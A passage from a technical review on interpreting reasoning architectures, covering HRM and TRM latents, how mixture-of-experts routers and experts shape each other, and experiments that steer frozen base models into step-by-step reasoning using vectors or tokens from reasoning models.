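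On mazes, patching and wiping give different results for which latent matters more. A foreign $z_L$ lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points from the fifth pass onwards, while a foreign $z_H$ did little harm until the last pass, where it lowered the share by 26 points. Yet wiping $z_H$ at every pass lowered it by 32.5 points, and wiping $z_L$ by only 8.5. Perhaps L can rebuild an empty latent from the maze and $z_H$, but cannot detect that a plausible route belongs to another maze. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that $z_L$ carries the route while the model works on it, and that $z_H$ matters most for the final output. This is reasonable, but the fall in valid routes only shows damage, whereas for Sudoku they were also able to show that the answer moved towards the other puzzle.

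The choice of measure matters here too. Wiping $z_H$ at every pass reduced the number of valid routes by a third but lowered the accuracy per maze cell by only 0.8 points, because most cells are fixed parts of the layout.

Probing doesn't distinguish the two latents. Probes were 88.3% accurate on $z_H$ and 88.2% accurate on $z_L$ at detecting whether a Sudoku digit clashed with another in its row. Removing the directions the probes used did no more harm than removing random ones. As with the robots that encoded an instruction without following it, information that a probe can find in a latent may play no part in the decision.

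### Gradual refinement or repeated guesses

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its solution from pass to pass. Ren and Liu found that this is true only on average. The average error over many Sudokus falls smoothly, but the error in a single puzzle usually stays flat for many passes and then suddenly drops to zero. The average is smooth because the drops happen at different passes in different puzzles. Part of the evidence for refinement is that moving a later $z_H$ into an earlier pass raises accuracy by up to 0.8 points. That gain is also an average, and it is equally consistent with sudden solutions.

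Ren and Liu treat H and L as a single unit, so their study can't separate the two roles. It does help explain why HRM fails on some puzzles. The latents sometimes settle into a state that represents a wrong answer with few rule violations, and the remaining passes may not move them out of it. The state they reach depends on where they start.

Renaming the digits of a Sudoku, for example by exchanging all 3s and 7s, gives the same puzzle in different symbols. When Ren and Liu ran HRM on nine renamed versions of each puzzle and took a majority vote, it solved 73.2% of the puzzles instead of 55.0%. The weights were the same, so HRM could already solve many of the puzzles it had failed when their digits were named differently. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* describes a similar dependence on the starting state in TRM.

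HRM also sometimes failed on Sudokus with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a stable correct answer only about 75% of the time. These failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added easier versions of the puzzles to the training data. They conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. That may be too strong for a model that solves more than half of these very hard puzzles, but the failures are difficult to reconcile with a planner that has learned a general strategy for Sudoku.

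### Local execution and global planning

If H plans for the whole grid while L works out the details, a disturbance in H should spread further than one in L. Miyanishi and Morimura tested this in the released HRM and TRM models by adding noise to one cell's latent and measuring how much of the resulting change stayed nearby, for example in the same 3-by-3 box of a Sudoku. In both models and on all three kinds of puzzle, changes within H stayed at least as local as changes within L, although the difference for HRM on Sudoku was tiny. For HRM on mazes, the effects spread more widely when $z_H$ carried them into later cycles. H may therefore contribute to a global solution by accumulating local changes across cycles.

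Their gradient measurements fit the original idea better. On mazes, 33.1% of L's influence in HRM stayed on the same cell, compared with 22.5% of H's. On Sudoku, the figures were 28.9% and 20.5%. The two tests don't necessarily contradict each other, because only the cell itself counted as local in the gradient test, while a whole neighbourhood did in the noise test. Miyanishi and Morimura give more weight to the noise test because it actually changes the model.

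The largest difference between the slow and fast roles appeared in TRM, which has only one network. On mazes, 58.0% of a disturbance stayed nearby when the network was updating $z_H$, but only 3.2%, close to chance, when it was updating $z_L$. The same weights therefore behave differently depending on which latent they update and when. Slow and fast roles can develop without a second module, so finding them in HRM wouldn't show that they depend on H having its own weights.

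## Mixture-of-experts models: the router and the experts it trains

Whereas TRM gives one network two roles, a mixture-of-experts language model has many networks for one role. In a transformer layer, a pool of separate feed-forward networks, the *experts*, replaces the usual feed-forward step, and a *router* picks a few experts for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 32 experts per layer and runs 4 of them for each token. In this report's terms, the router is the controller and the experts are the learned network.

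The router is small. It holds one vector per expert, and the closer that vector matches the token's vector $x$, the higher the expert's score. The router converts the scores into routing weights $g_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 and runs only the experts with the highest weights. The output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $T$ is the set of selected experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The layer adds $y$ to the residual stream. The router therefore controls the experts in two ways, by selecting them and by multiplying what they produce.

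### Splitting a change in the output

The token's vector $x$ appears twice in each term of the sum, so anything that changes it affects both the routing weights and the experts' outputs. As long as the same experts run, a small change in the output splits into two parts:

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_{i \in T} \Delta g_i\,E_i(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,\Delta E_i$$

The first sum, the routing effect, comes from reweighting the experts. The second, the expert effect, comes from the experts computing something different. The formula leaves out the interaction term, $\sum \Delta g_i\,\Delta E_i$.

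In an invented example, the token is "bank", and the layer's output is a single number added to the raw score for "loan" as the next word. Expert A raises that score and expert B lowers it. Someone edits an earlier sentence, which changes the vector for "bank".

| | Weight of A | Output of A | Weight of B | Output of B | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 2.20 |
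| After | 0.7 | 5.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 3.55 |

The routing effect is 0.1 × 5 + (−0.1) × (−2) = 0.70. The expert effect is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. The interaction is 0.1 × 0.5 + (−0.1) × 1 = −0.05, so the total is 1.35. If all the changes were a tenth as large, the two effects would be 0.07 each and the interaction −0.0005, so the interaction is negligible for small changes.

The split fails when the set of selected experts changes. Suppose the layer runs only the expert with the higher weight, and the weights are 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B. The output is 0.51 × 5 = 2.55. A small edit swaps the two weights, so B runs instead of A, and the output drops to 0.51 × (−2) = −1.02. The formula includes only A, the expert that ran before the edit, so it predicts a fall of 0.10 instead of 3.57. Making the edit smaller doesn't help, because the output still jumps when the selection changes.

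An experimenter can still compare the two runs directly, but this requires B's output for the original token, which the model never computed. B may also have had little training on similar tokens. Even with that output, the interaction is no longer negligible, because B's weight starts at zero and any difference between B's outputs for the two inputs counts entirely as interaction.

### How the router and the experts shape each other

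An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it, and the router learns only from the experts that ran. The prediction error on a token therefore doesn't show whether an expert that didn't run would have done better.

The two sides also learn in the same direction. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive the gradients for a token that goes to expert $i$:

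$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i\,x \qquad\qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = \delta_{i,k}\,x$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $r_i$ is the router's vector for expert $i$, and $w_{i,k}$ holds the input weights of one neuron in that expert. The factors $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers, so each training step changes both $r_i$ and $w_{i,k}$ by a multiple of the same vector $x$. After billions of tokens, both vectors are largely sums over the same tokens, weighted differently.

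In OLMoE and two other trained models, experts responded more strongly to tokens with higher router scores. Ahrac and colleagues removed the router's direction from the input of the selected experts in OLMoE, holding the selection and the routing weights fixed so that only the expert effect could change. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. The experts therefore use the same information as the router, and an edit to that information will usually change both the routing and the expert effect.

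Earlier layers also affect routing because they produce the vector the router receives. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, gave a small model the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank". In the first of three routing steps, the experts selected for the two phrases overlapped by only 14%. The word was the same, so the difference came from what earlier layers had added to its vector.

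Load balancing also affects which experts a token goes to. Without it, routers tend towards the module collapse that Kirsch and colleagues describe, so developers commonly add a penalty for uneven use of the experts. The standard penalty depends on the scores of all experts, so every token adjusts every router vector, including those of experts that never processed it. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each from the same starting weights, one with this penalty and the other with a correction that affects only the selection of experts. In the three layers they measured, the average similarity between router vectors (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with the correction. Because of load balancing, a token may go to an expert partly because that expert was underused, which makes the choice weaker evidence of what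 the expert is good at.

Much of what a router learns may simply be a record of past assignments. Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with a running average of the tokens each expert had received, and sent each new token to the expert with the most similar average. The model was only modestly worse at predicting text.

### Training with a fixed router

If the experts adapt to whatever tokens they get, the router may not need to learn at all. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, tested this by permanently assigning every token in the vocabulary to one of 64 experts before training. They compared this with a Switch Transformer, which has a learned router. The scores below are perplexities on online discussions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

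| Router | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | 24.90 |
| Learned, without load balancing | 24.80 |
| Learned, with load balancing | 23.65 |
| Fixed: each token to a random expert | 23.22 |
| Fixed: similar tokens to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Fixed: by position in the text | 25.07 |
| Fixed: by the token to be predicted | 1.97 |

The random assignment beat the learned router. Each token's expert is chosen at random but then stays fixed, so the word "loan" always goes to the same expert, which can adapt to it from the first training step. Routing by position is just as consistent but has little to do with content, and it did no better than a model without experts. The routing therefore needs to depend on content but doesn't have to be learned.

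The last row shows a router that was deliberately given the answer. It can't output the answer directly, but its choice of one of 64 experts can convey up to 6 bits of information, enough to make the prediction almost trivial. A controller that only selects can therefore determine most of the output's content.

These models are small and old by current standards, and fixed routing didn't always do better. With 16 experts in each of five layers, the learned router scored 23.00 and the fixed one 23.21, where lower is better. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning to route matters more when there are few experts.

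Nobody knows the correct way to divide language among experts, so it is hard to tell how far a learned router falls short. The synthetic tasks in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* avoid this problem because they consist of 2 to 32 known rules, and the models have one module per rule. In one version, the router receives only the rule's label, so it only has to give each label its own module. Across some 20,000 trained models, these routers still left some modules underused and gave others several rules, and the problem grew with the number of rules. Since the router had exactly the information it needed, the difficulty must come from learning the routing and the modules together.

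However, poor specialisation may reduce accuracy only slightly. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary training spreads each task over many experts, while adding a training objective that ties tasks to experts produces a clear match between them, with about the same accuracy. Ternovtsii and Bilak also cite their companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), in which five differently built routing systems reached perplexities within one point of each other. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the experts have divided the work in a way people would recognise.

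*UniPool* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how early in training the assignment of experts starts to matter. Normally, each expert belongs to one layer from the start of training. In this design, all layers share one pool for the first 2,000 steps, about 3% of training, and then each expert is locked to a single layer. The table gives the prediction error for the paper's smallest model.

| Assignment of experts to layers | Error |
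|---|---|
| Ordinary design | 1.9317 |
| Random, locked before training | 1.9319 |
| Random, locked after 2,000 steps | 1.9173 |
| Based on each layer's use, locked after 2,000 steps | 1.9040 |

Locking a random assignment before training makes no difference, because untrained experts are interchangeable. Locking one after 2,000 steps loses about half of the gain from the shared pool, even though 97% of training remains to repair the mismatch. This loss is much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the ordinary design, which was about 0.002.

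*Monkey Jump* (2026) appears to find the opposite. It keeps a router the same but shuffles which small add-on network each of the router's outputs controls, and performance hardly changes over ten shuffles. But the paper attributes this to the model learning to use whichever add-on it gets, which implies that training followed the shuffle, so the test is similar to UniPool's random assignment before training.

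### Replacing the router in a trained model

One might expect run-time tests to show a large effect, since the experts were trained with this router. Huang and colleagues tested three trained models by replacing the router with random choice in each layer of the deeper half, one layer at a time. They averaged the results over five standard tests.

| Model | Own router | One layer random |
|---|---|---|
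| Qwen1.5-MoE | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.0% | 72.1% |

The losses are surprisingly small. Huang and colleagues conclude that the experts within a deep layer differ only weakly. The losses may also be small because the residual stream carries the token's vector past the disturbed layer and all the other routers still work. Randomising every layer at once could do far more damage than the sum of these losses.

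Some models also have *shared experts*, which process every token whatever the router selects. According to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), random routing in the early and middle layers does much less harm in a model with shared experts than in one without. Removing a shared expert does far more harm than removing a routed one. When random routing does little harm in such a model, part of the reason is that the router controls only a small share of what the experts contribute.

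An average over many tokens can also hide the ones for which the route matters. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) holds the model fixed and compares the router's choice for a token with other sets of experts that use the same amount of compute. It scores each set by the probability that set gives to the next token in a correct solution. The router's preferences agree well with these scores for tokens that the model predicts confidently, but they don't indicate the best route for the uncertain tokens on which difficult reasoning depends. Better routes exist for those tokens but remain unused.

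This comparison favours the alternatives because it picks the best of many sampled routes after the correct token is known, and some of those routes would do better by chance. More convincingly, retraining only the last layer's router, with every expert frozen, changed how often two models solved competition mathematics problems within a set number of attempts. At least some of the errors therefore came from the choice of experts. The existing experts could already solve those problems, and retraining one router takes much less compute than retraining the experts.

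### A complete record of one routing pathway

To explain why a router chose an expert, one has to trace its input back through all the earlier layers. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, make part of this history explicit. They add a scratchpad of 128 numbers for each token, which the routers receive and the experts don't. After each layer, the model adds an update to the scratchpad, called a write. The scratchpad's contribution to the difference in score between experts $a$ and $b$ is then an exact sum over the earlier writes:

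$$m_{a,b} = \sum_{\ell} (w_a - w_b)\cdot \Delta s_\ell$$

Here $\Delta s_\ell$ is the write from layer $\ell$, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the router's weights for reading the scratchpad. Javat and Kazakov call this sum the routing ledger.

They built the design into two models of about 1.4 billion parameters, starting from the smaller models SmolLM2 and Gemma. The routers came to depend heavily on the scratchpad. Removing its contribution from a router, with everything else fixed, changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in the SmolLM2 version and 69.9% in the Gemma version. Writes older than the latest one made up over 90% of the ledger's total absolute value.

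The paper keeps apart three questions that are easy to confuse:

- *Provenance*: which writes add up to the score that the router actually computed? The ledger answers this exactly, but only for the scratchpad, since the router also receives the ordinary vector $x$.
- *Attribution after the fact*: which earlier components seem to have influenced the choice, judging by the activity of a finished model? This works on ordinary models without a scratchpad, but the answer is an estimate.
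- *Sensitivity to intervention*: what would change if one write were missing and the rest of the model ran again?

Provenance and sensitivity can differ. Suppose a router prefers expert A to expert B by 2 points, and the ledger lists +3 from layer 2 and −1 from layer 5. If layer 5 wrote only in response to layer 2's write, removing layer 2's write would remove both entries and reduce the preference from 2 to 0. Layer 2's contribution is therefore 3 by provenance and 2 by sensitivity, and both numbers are correct.

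Javat and Kazakov measured how well different scores predict the effect of removing a write. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Score | SmolLM2 version | Gemma version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the write | 0.187 | 0.341 |
| Ledger entry | 0.369 | 0.823 |
| Gradient × write | 0.769 | 0.890 |

The exact record predicts worse than the gradient estimate, because the gradient also reflects how later layers respond. This ranking won't hold everywhere, since gradients did very badly for the robot model π0.5. These figures also come from only one training run per model. An after-the-fact method applied to ordinary versions of the two models reached 0.570 and 0.620, but those numbers aren't directly comparable because the method ranks different components.

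The model also holds this information in its ordinary vectors, where a probe predicted later routing slightly better than a probe on the scratchpad did. An auditor who needs a faithful account of what entered a routing score should use the ledger. An engineer deciding which write to change should use gradients, then test the result by removing that write.

### Does an expert have a subject?

If experts specialized in subjects such as medicine or law, as people often imagine, a list of the selected experts would explain a good deal about each decision. Ternovtsii and Bilak present the best case for specialization, using a model with 1,024 very small experts in each of its 8 layers. Each expert responds to a single direction in the token's vector and adds a single direction to the residual stream. To find out what an expert does, they looked for the words whose scores its output raises most.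 One expert raises the scores of "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another raises those of the names of European capitals.

Pushing the routing towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. Rewriting that expert's output lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on unrelated ones.

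These interventions aren't equally informative. The push shifts the routing weights of every expert in the layer, so its effect may not come from the target expert alone. It also interferes with other pushes. The time effect fell from 567% to 41% when Ternovtsii and Bilak also pushed towards a geographic expert in the same layer, but only to 513% when the second target was a numbers expert in a different layer. For the blocking test, they report that blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. A layer runs only a handful of its 1,024 experts, so a random one was almost certainly idle anyway. Blocking another expert that was running would have been a fairer comparison. The rewriting test is the cleanest because it changes only what one expert adds, not which experts that layer uses.

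An expert that writes in one direction can still raise the scores of a mixture of unrelated words, so it need not have a single meaning, although the paper calls its experts "monosemantic by construction". The researchers inspected the experts and found that only 15% are clear specialists and 65% are moderately mixed.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, examined larger models with far fewer and bigger experts per layer, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the activity into features, found the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert, and grouped all the features into about 50 topics. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if the features were assigned at random. One expert is active both for C programming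 instructions and for herbs and spices.

The experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but far from limited to a single subject. The method may exaggerate the spread somewhat because it credits each feature to at most one expert, even when experts share it. But only a very large bias could make an expert with one topic appear to have eleven.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for why one expert handles unrelated subjects. Two unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute if a training batch contains only a few subjects, because the load-balancing penalty then forces the router to spread each subject over many experts. Lasy and colleagues had a language model write a description of each expert from its features, and a second model used it to predict when the expert would be active. The predictions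 scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing "active" gives 0.26. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. The descriptions are clearly better than the token lists, but they still leave much of the routing unexplained.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Ternovtsii and Bilak mostly describe what an expert adds to the output, while Lasy and colleagues describe which tokens the router sends to it. Rewriting the geographic expert shows that it matters for place names in prompts about places, but it doesn't rule out other roles. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about reports of experts that specialise in a language or control refusals. For example, Spanish may be a small part of what an expert does, even if the expert is often active on Spanish text.

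RouterInterp is better evidence about the large experts in current language models, because Ternovtsii and Bilak's model has at most 84 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia text. An investigator can still test whether a particular expert changed the output for a particular token. But calling it "the medical expert" and then reading every later activation as medical reasoning would be a mistake. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the combination of selected experts may be easier to interpret than any single one. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of its 32 experts for each token, so there are 35,960 possible combinations per layer.

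## Steering a base model into reasoning: who knows how and who knows when

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model train alongside their router, so their abilities always depend partly on it. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a controller to a finished network whose weights stay frozen. If the network then solves problems it used to fail, the ability either was already in its weights or came from the controller's signal. Such experiments test whether a language model can already reason step by step and only lacks a signal for when to do it.

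### How later layers change an added vector

The signal is usually a steering vector $v$, which researchers add to the residual stream at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the stream's vector for one token, and the number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. As with the task signal in the Stroop unit, later nonlinear steps make the effect depend on what else $h$ contains. Attention heads also carry the change to later tokens, and each word the model then writes becomes part of its input.

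In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, to report when someone was steering it. They then added vectors for concepts such as "London" at layer 28 and followed the resulting changes through the later layers. At first, the changes had an average similarity of only about 0.2 to the direction that later signals steering. By layer 41, the similarity had risen to about 0.75.

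To test whether this rotation matters, they skipped the layers in between and added vectors directly at layer 41. With the original vector, the model reported steering with probability 0.326, about the same as with random noise (0.309). With the rotated vector, the probability was 0.503, almost exactly the same as when steering at layer 28. The original vector therefore works only because the intervening layers change it. Still, a single formula fitted on other concepts predicted the rotated vectors well, so this dependence on the later layers is fairly regular.

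Detection also depends on the vector's strength and on the layer where it is added. The model rarely detected vectors at strengths below 1, but detected over 90% at strength 2. When the researchers trained and tested it with vectors added a quarter of the way through the layers, it reported steering on every trial, including those without a vector.

The effect also depends on where the vector comes from. For example, to make a model's replies emoji-heavy, one can record its activity while it processes an emoji-filled answer, or at the end of a prompt that asks for emojis, before any answer exists. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared such sources in three models, using the best layer and strength for each. Across several kinds of task, the average success rate was 0.198 for vectors averaged over finished answers and 0.476 for vectors from the end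 of the prompt. They conclude that the best vectors come from states in which the model is about to produce the behaviour. A vector can therefore represent a behaviour clearly but trigger it poorly.

### A base model guided by a reasoning model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses steering vectors to compare base models with reasoning models. A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. A reasoning model is a base model that has had further training and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. That training may use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or distillation, in which the model imitates reasoning written by a stronger model.

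They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model decides how to steer it. They first sorted reasoning into kinds of step, using 430,122 sentences that reasoning models wrote in response to exam questions. They averaged the models' activity over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Limiting the autoencoder to between 5 and 50 features, with at most three active per sentence, in effect made it sort the sentences into groups. Another language model named the groups, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Stating Known Equations". Ten to twenty groups were enough to describe the sentences reasonably well.

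The autoencoder's features describe how sentences differ, but adding them to a network does not necessarily cause the behaviour, so the researchers trained a separate vector for each group. They gave the frozen base model a chain of reasoning up to a sentence from that group, then adjusted the vector so that adding it made that sentence as probable as possible. They also trained a general "bias vector" on randomly chosen reasoning to capture what all the reasoning has in common.

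When the hybrid solves a problem, the reasoning model processes the text so far, and the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activity to a group. The hybrid adds that group's vector to the base model. It tries several strengths and token ranges, then keeps the candidate token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability.

The table shows the October 2025 results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. R1-Distill models imitate DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from the makers of the Qwen base models.

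| Base model | Reasoning model | Base alone | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
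| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

Venhoff and colleagues concluded from the last row that a base model already has the mechanisms of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches it when to use them.

The Llama result is harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, steering raised Llama's score from 37.8% to 63.4%, closing more than half of the gap. It hardly helped on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Llama may lack the skills for these problems, or the vectors may fail to trigger those skills. Venhoff and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that vectors are poorer in small models. A failure to steer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a skill, though success can show that it has one.

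### Wrong vectors and wrong choices

For the Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ pair, the researchers also ran the hybrid with parts of the steering removed or randomised.

| Condition | MATH500 score | Gain over bias vector alone |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% | |
| Bias vector alone | 76.8% | |
| Bias vector, group vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 1.0 |
| Bias vector, random vectors in place of group vectors | 77.2% | 0.4 |
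| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 7.6 |

The bias vector alone provides 13.4 of the 21 points that the full hybrid gains. This vector is the same for every kind of step, so the controller doesn't need to choose a kind of reasoning to get nearly two thirds of the gain. The researchers found that the base model's own answers were mostly bare lists of steps that jumped straight to formulas, while the answers steered with this vector were fuller explanations. Much of what the base model lacked was apparently a way of writing that helps it get the answer right.

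The other 7.6 points do depend on choosing the right vector. Learned vectors in a random order add 1.0 point (five problems) and random vectors add 0.4 (two problems), and both gains could easily be chance. The interaction term is 84.4 − 77.8 − 77.2 + 76.8 = 6.2 points, about four fifths of the 7.6. The learned directions and the reasoning model's choices each add little without the other, so the experiment doesn't show that either matters more.

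As described, these controls change only the vectors or the choice between them, so the hybrid presumably still kept whichever candidate token the reasoning model preferred. That selection may account for part of the 13.4 points credited to the bias vector.

### When the timing contains part of the solution

Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors can't hold the answers to hundreds of different problems, so they must activate abilities that the base model already has. This is convincing for the vectors themselves, but the controller also chooses which vector to apply at each steered token, and each choice among 15 can convey up to 3.9 bits. Sixty steered tokens could therefore convey over 230 bits, while a three-digit answer takes only 10. The hash-layer experiments of Roller and colleagues showed how much information a controller with access to the answer can convey through its selections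 alone.

The hybrid almost certainly has no such code, because training gave each vector the same function in every problem. The choices can still depend on the solution without one. A teacher who says "check that" only after a mistake is triggering a skill that the pupils already have, but is also telling them that there is a mistake, which they wouldn't learn from being told to check every calculation.

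An example in a later version of the study asks for the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| when the quadratic *ax*² + *bx* + *c* stays between −1 and 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The hybrid first gets 1, then writes that this "seems to be an underestimation". It tries *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1, and reaches the correct answer, 17. The base model fails without steering. If the reasoning model triggered the check because it had already detected that 1 was too low, then choosing when to check required some of the skill needed to solve the problem.

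Choosing the vectors at random doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it removes both the sensible order of steps and any hints about the particular problem. A more informative test would let a small network choose the vectors from the base model's activity alone. If the hybrid still did well, the timing would not depend on another model that can solve the problem.

The vectors can also carry information. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report when they were being steered, then tested them on new concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the concept in 71.2% of trials, with no false alarms. Before this training, it had detected only 7.9%. Vectors for reasoning steps are less specific than a vector for a concept such as London, but they may also do more than trigger a behavior.

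Detecting a steering vector didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions, and Gemma gave the intended wrong answer in 39.6% of trials after the detection training, up from 14.1% before. One reason is that untrained models often produced garbled text under strong steering, while the trained ones gave fluent wrong answers. So a model that accurately reports being steered can't necessarily correct for it.

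### What "gap recovered" measures

The percentage in the first table comes from three scores:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

The 91% figure measures only how far one intervention moves one score, so it doesn't mean that the base model deserves 91% of the credit for reasoning and the reasoning model's training deserves the other 9%.

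When the gap is small, a few problems can change the percentage a lot. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B with R1-Distill recovered 81.8% of the gap, but the gap was only 2.2 points. In the smallest pair, the base model scored 83.8%, while the hybrid and the reasoning model both scored 80.8%. The formula gives 100% for this pair because the hybrid lost as much as the reasoning model did, but Venhoff and colleagues sensibly enter 0%.

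Recovery also depends on the base score, and the MATH500 table lists two for Qwen2.5-32B, 59.4% and 63.4%. If the R1-Distill pair used the higher one, its recovery would fall from 57% to 50%.

Dividing credit between the hybrid's two models gives a very different result. The base model alone scores 63.4%, QwQ alone 86.4%, and the hybrid 84.4%. Removing the base model and letting QwQ answer would raise the score by 2 points, so the base model's contribution by ablation is negative. If the score with neither model is zero, the Shapley values are 53.7 points for QwQ and 30.7 for the base model.

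These numbers are correct, but they are interesting only because the controller, which contains a complete solver, has to act through a narrow channel. A recovery of 91% means the base model's weights and this channel are together *sufficient* for nearly the same score. The less the channel can convey, the stronger the evidence that the base model has the skill.

### The revised experiment

The ICML 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs of models and makes a narrower claim than the October version. The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled models. On MATH500, it recovered 14.3% for Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ, the pair for which the October version reported 91%. The October version used QwQ as its example of reinforcement learning, but the revision classifies QwQ's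 training as mixed.

The difference between the two kinds of training is plausible because reinforcement learning can only reward reasoning that a model already sometimes produces, while distillation shows it a stronger model's reasoning, which may be new to it. But the distilled models may just write in a way that is harder to evoke with a few vectors. The hybrid achieved less for the distilled pairs even though it steered more of their tokens, 12% to 24% compared with 5% to 12% for the purely reinforcement-trained pairs.

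Venhoff and colleagues changed much of the method, so the fall from 91% to 14.3% has no single explanation. The new hybrid steers where the two models disagree about the next token. A small trained network sets the strength of each vector according to the base model's current activity. This makes the controller more capable, so a high recovery is weaker evidence about the base model than before.

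The prompts also changed. In the October version, the base model was told to explain its reasoning step by step. In the revision it gets only the question, so that any reasoning must come from the steering, while the reasoning models are still told to reason step by step and box the answer. Part of the gap may therefore come from the missing instruction. In the smallest reinforcement-trained pair, 28% of the steered tokens on MATH500 were in the group "Answer Declarations", so some of the steering may only have helped the model state its answer clearly.

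The format of an answer can affect the score. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'*, rebuilt the October hybrid for the smallest pair and tried it on ten GSM8K problems. The scoring program marked several correct answers wrong because of how the hybrid had written them. A hand count showed that the hybrid solved six problems, the same number as the base model. Ten problems are too few to confirm or refute the original result, and this was the pair that steering had not helped anyway.

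Experiments that train only a very small addition to a model's weights provide better support. Ward, Riechers and Shai recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance this way, according to Venhoff and colleagues. The result also suggests that much of the ability was already present, although small weight changes can teach new behaviour as well as trigger old behaviour.

### Handing over single tokens

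In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replace individual tokens instead of using vectors. Their base model, Qwen3-0.6B, generates an answer while a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, processes the same text. Where their predictions for the next token differ strongly, the reasoning model generates that token and the base model continues. Replacing about 8% of the tokens recovered most of the reasoning model's performance on mathematics problems.

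With this help, the small model outperformed the reasoning-trained model of its own size. Measured against that model, the gap recovered is more than 100%, so it can't be a share of credit. The result is also weaker evidence of hidden abilities than the steering experiment, because the guiding model has 13 times as many weights and each token it writes can contain knowledge the base model lacks. It does show that a few tokens can determine how the rest of the answer goes.

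Shen and colleagues believe that these tokens are mostly decisions about how to approach a problem. The strongest disagreements cluster around the first twentieth of the answer. Words related to planning make up 1.89% of all tokens and 14.13% of the top 1% by disagreement, but by this classification about 86% of the strongest disagreements are not about planning. In the revised steering experiment, "Performing Calculations" was the most common group for the 32-billion-weight reinforcement-trained pair on MATH500, with 37% of steered tokens. The two findings could be compatible, since starting a calculation is also a decision about what to do next.

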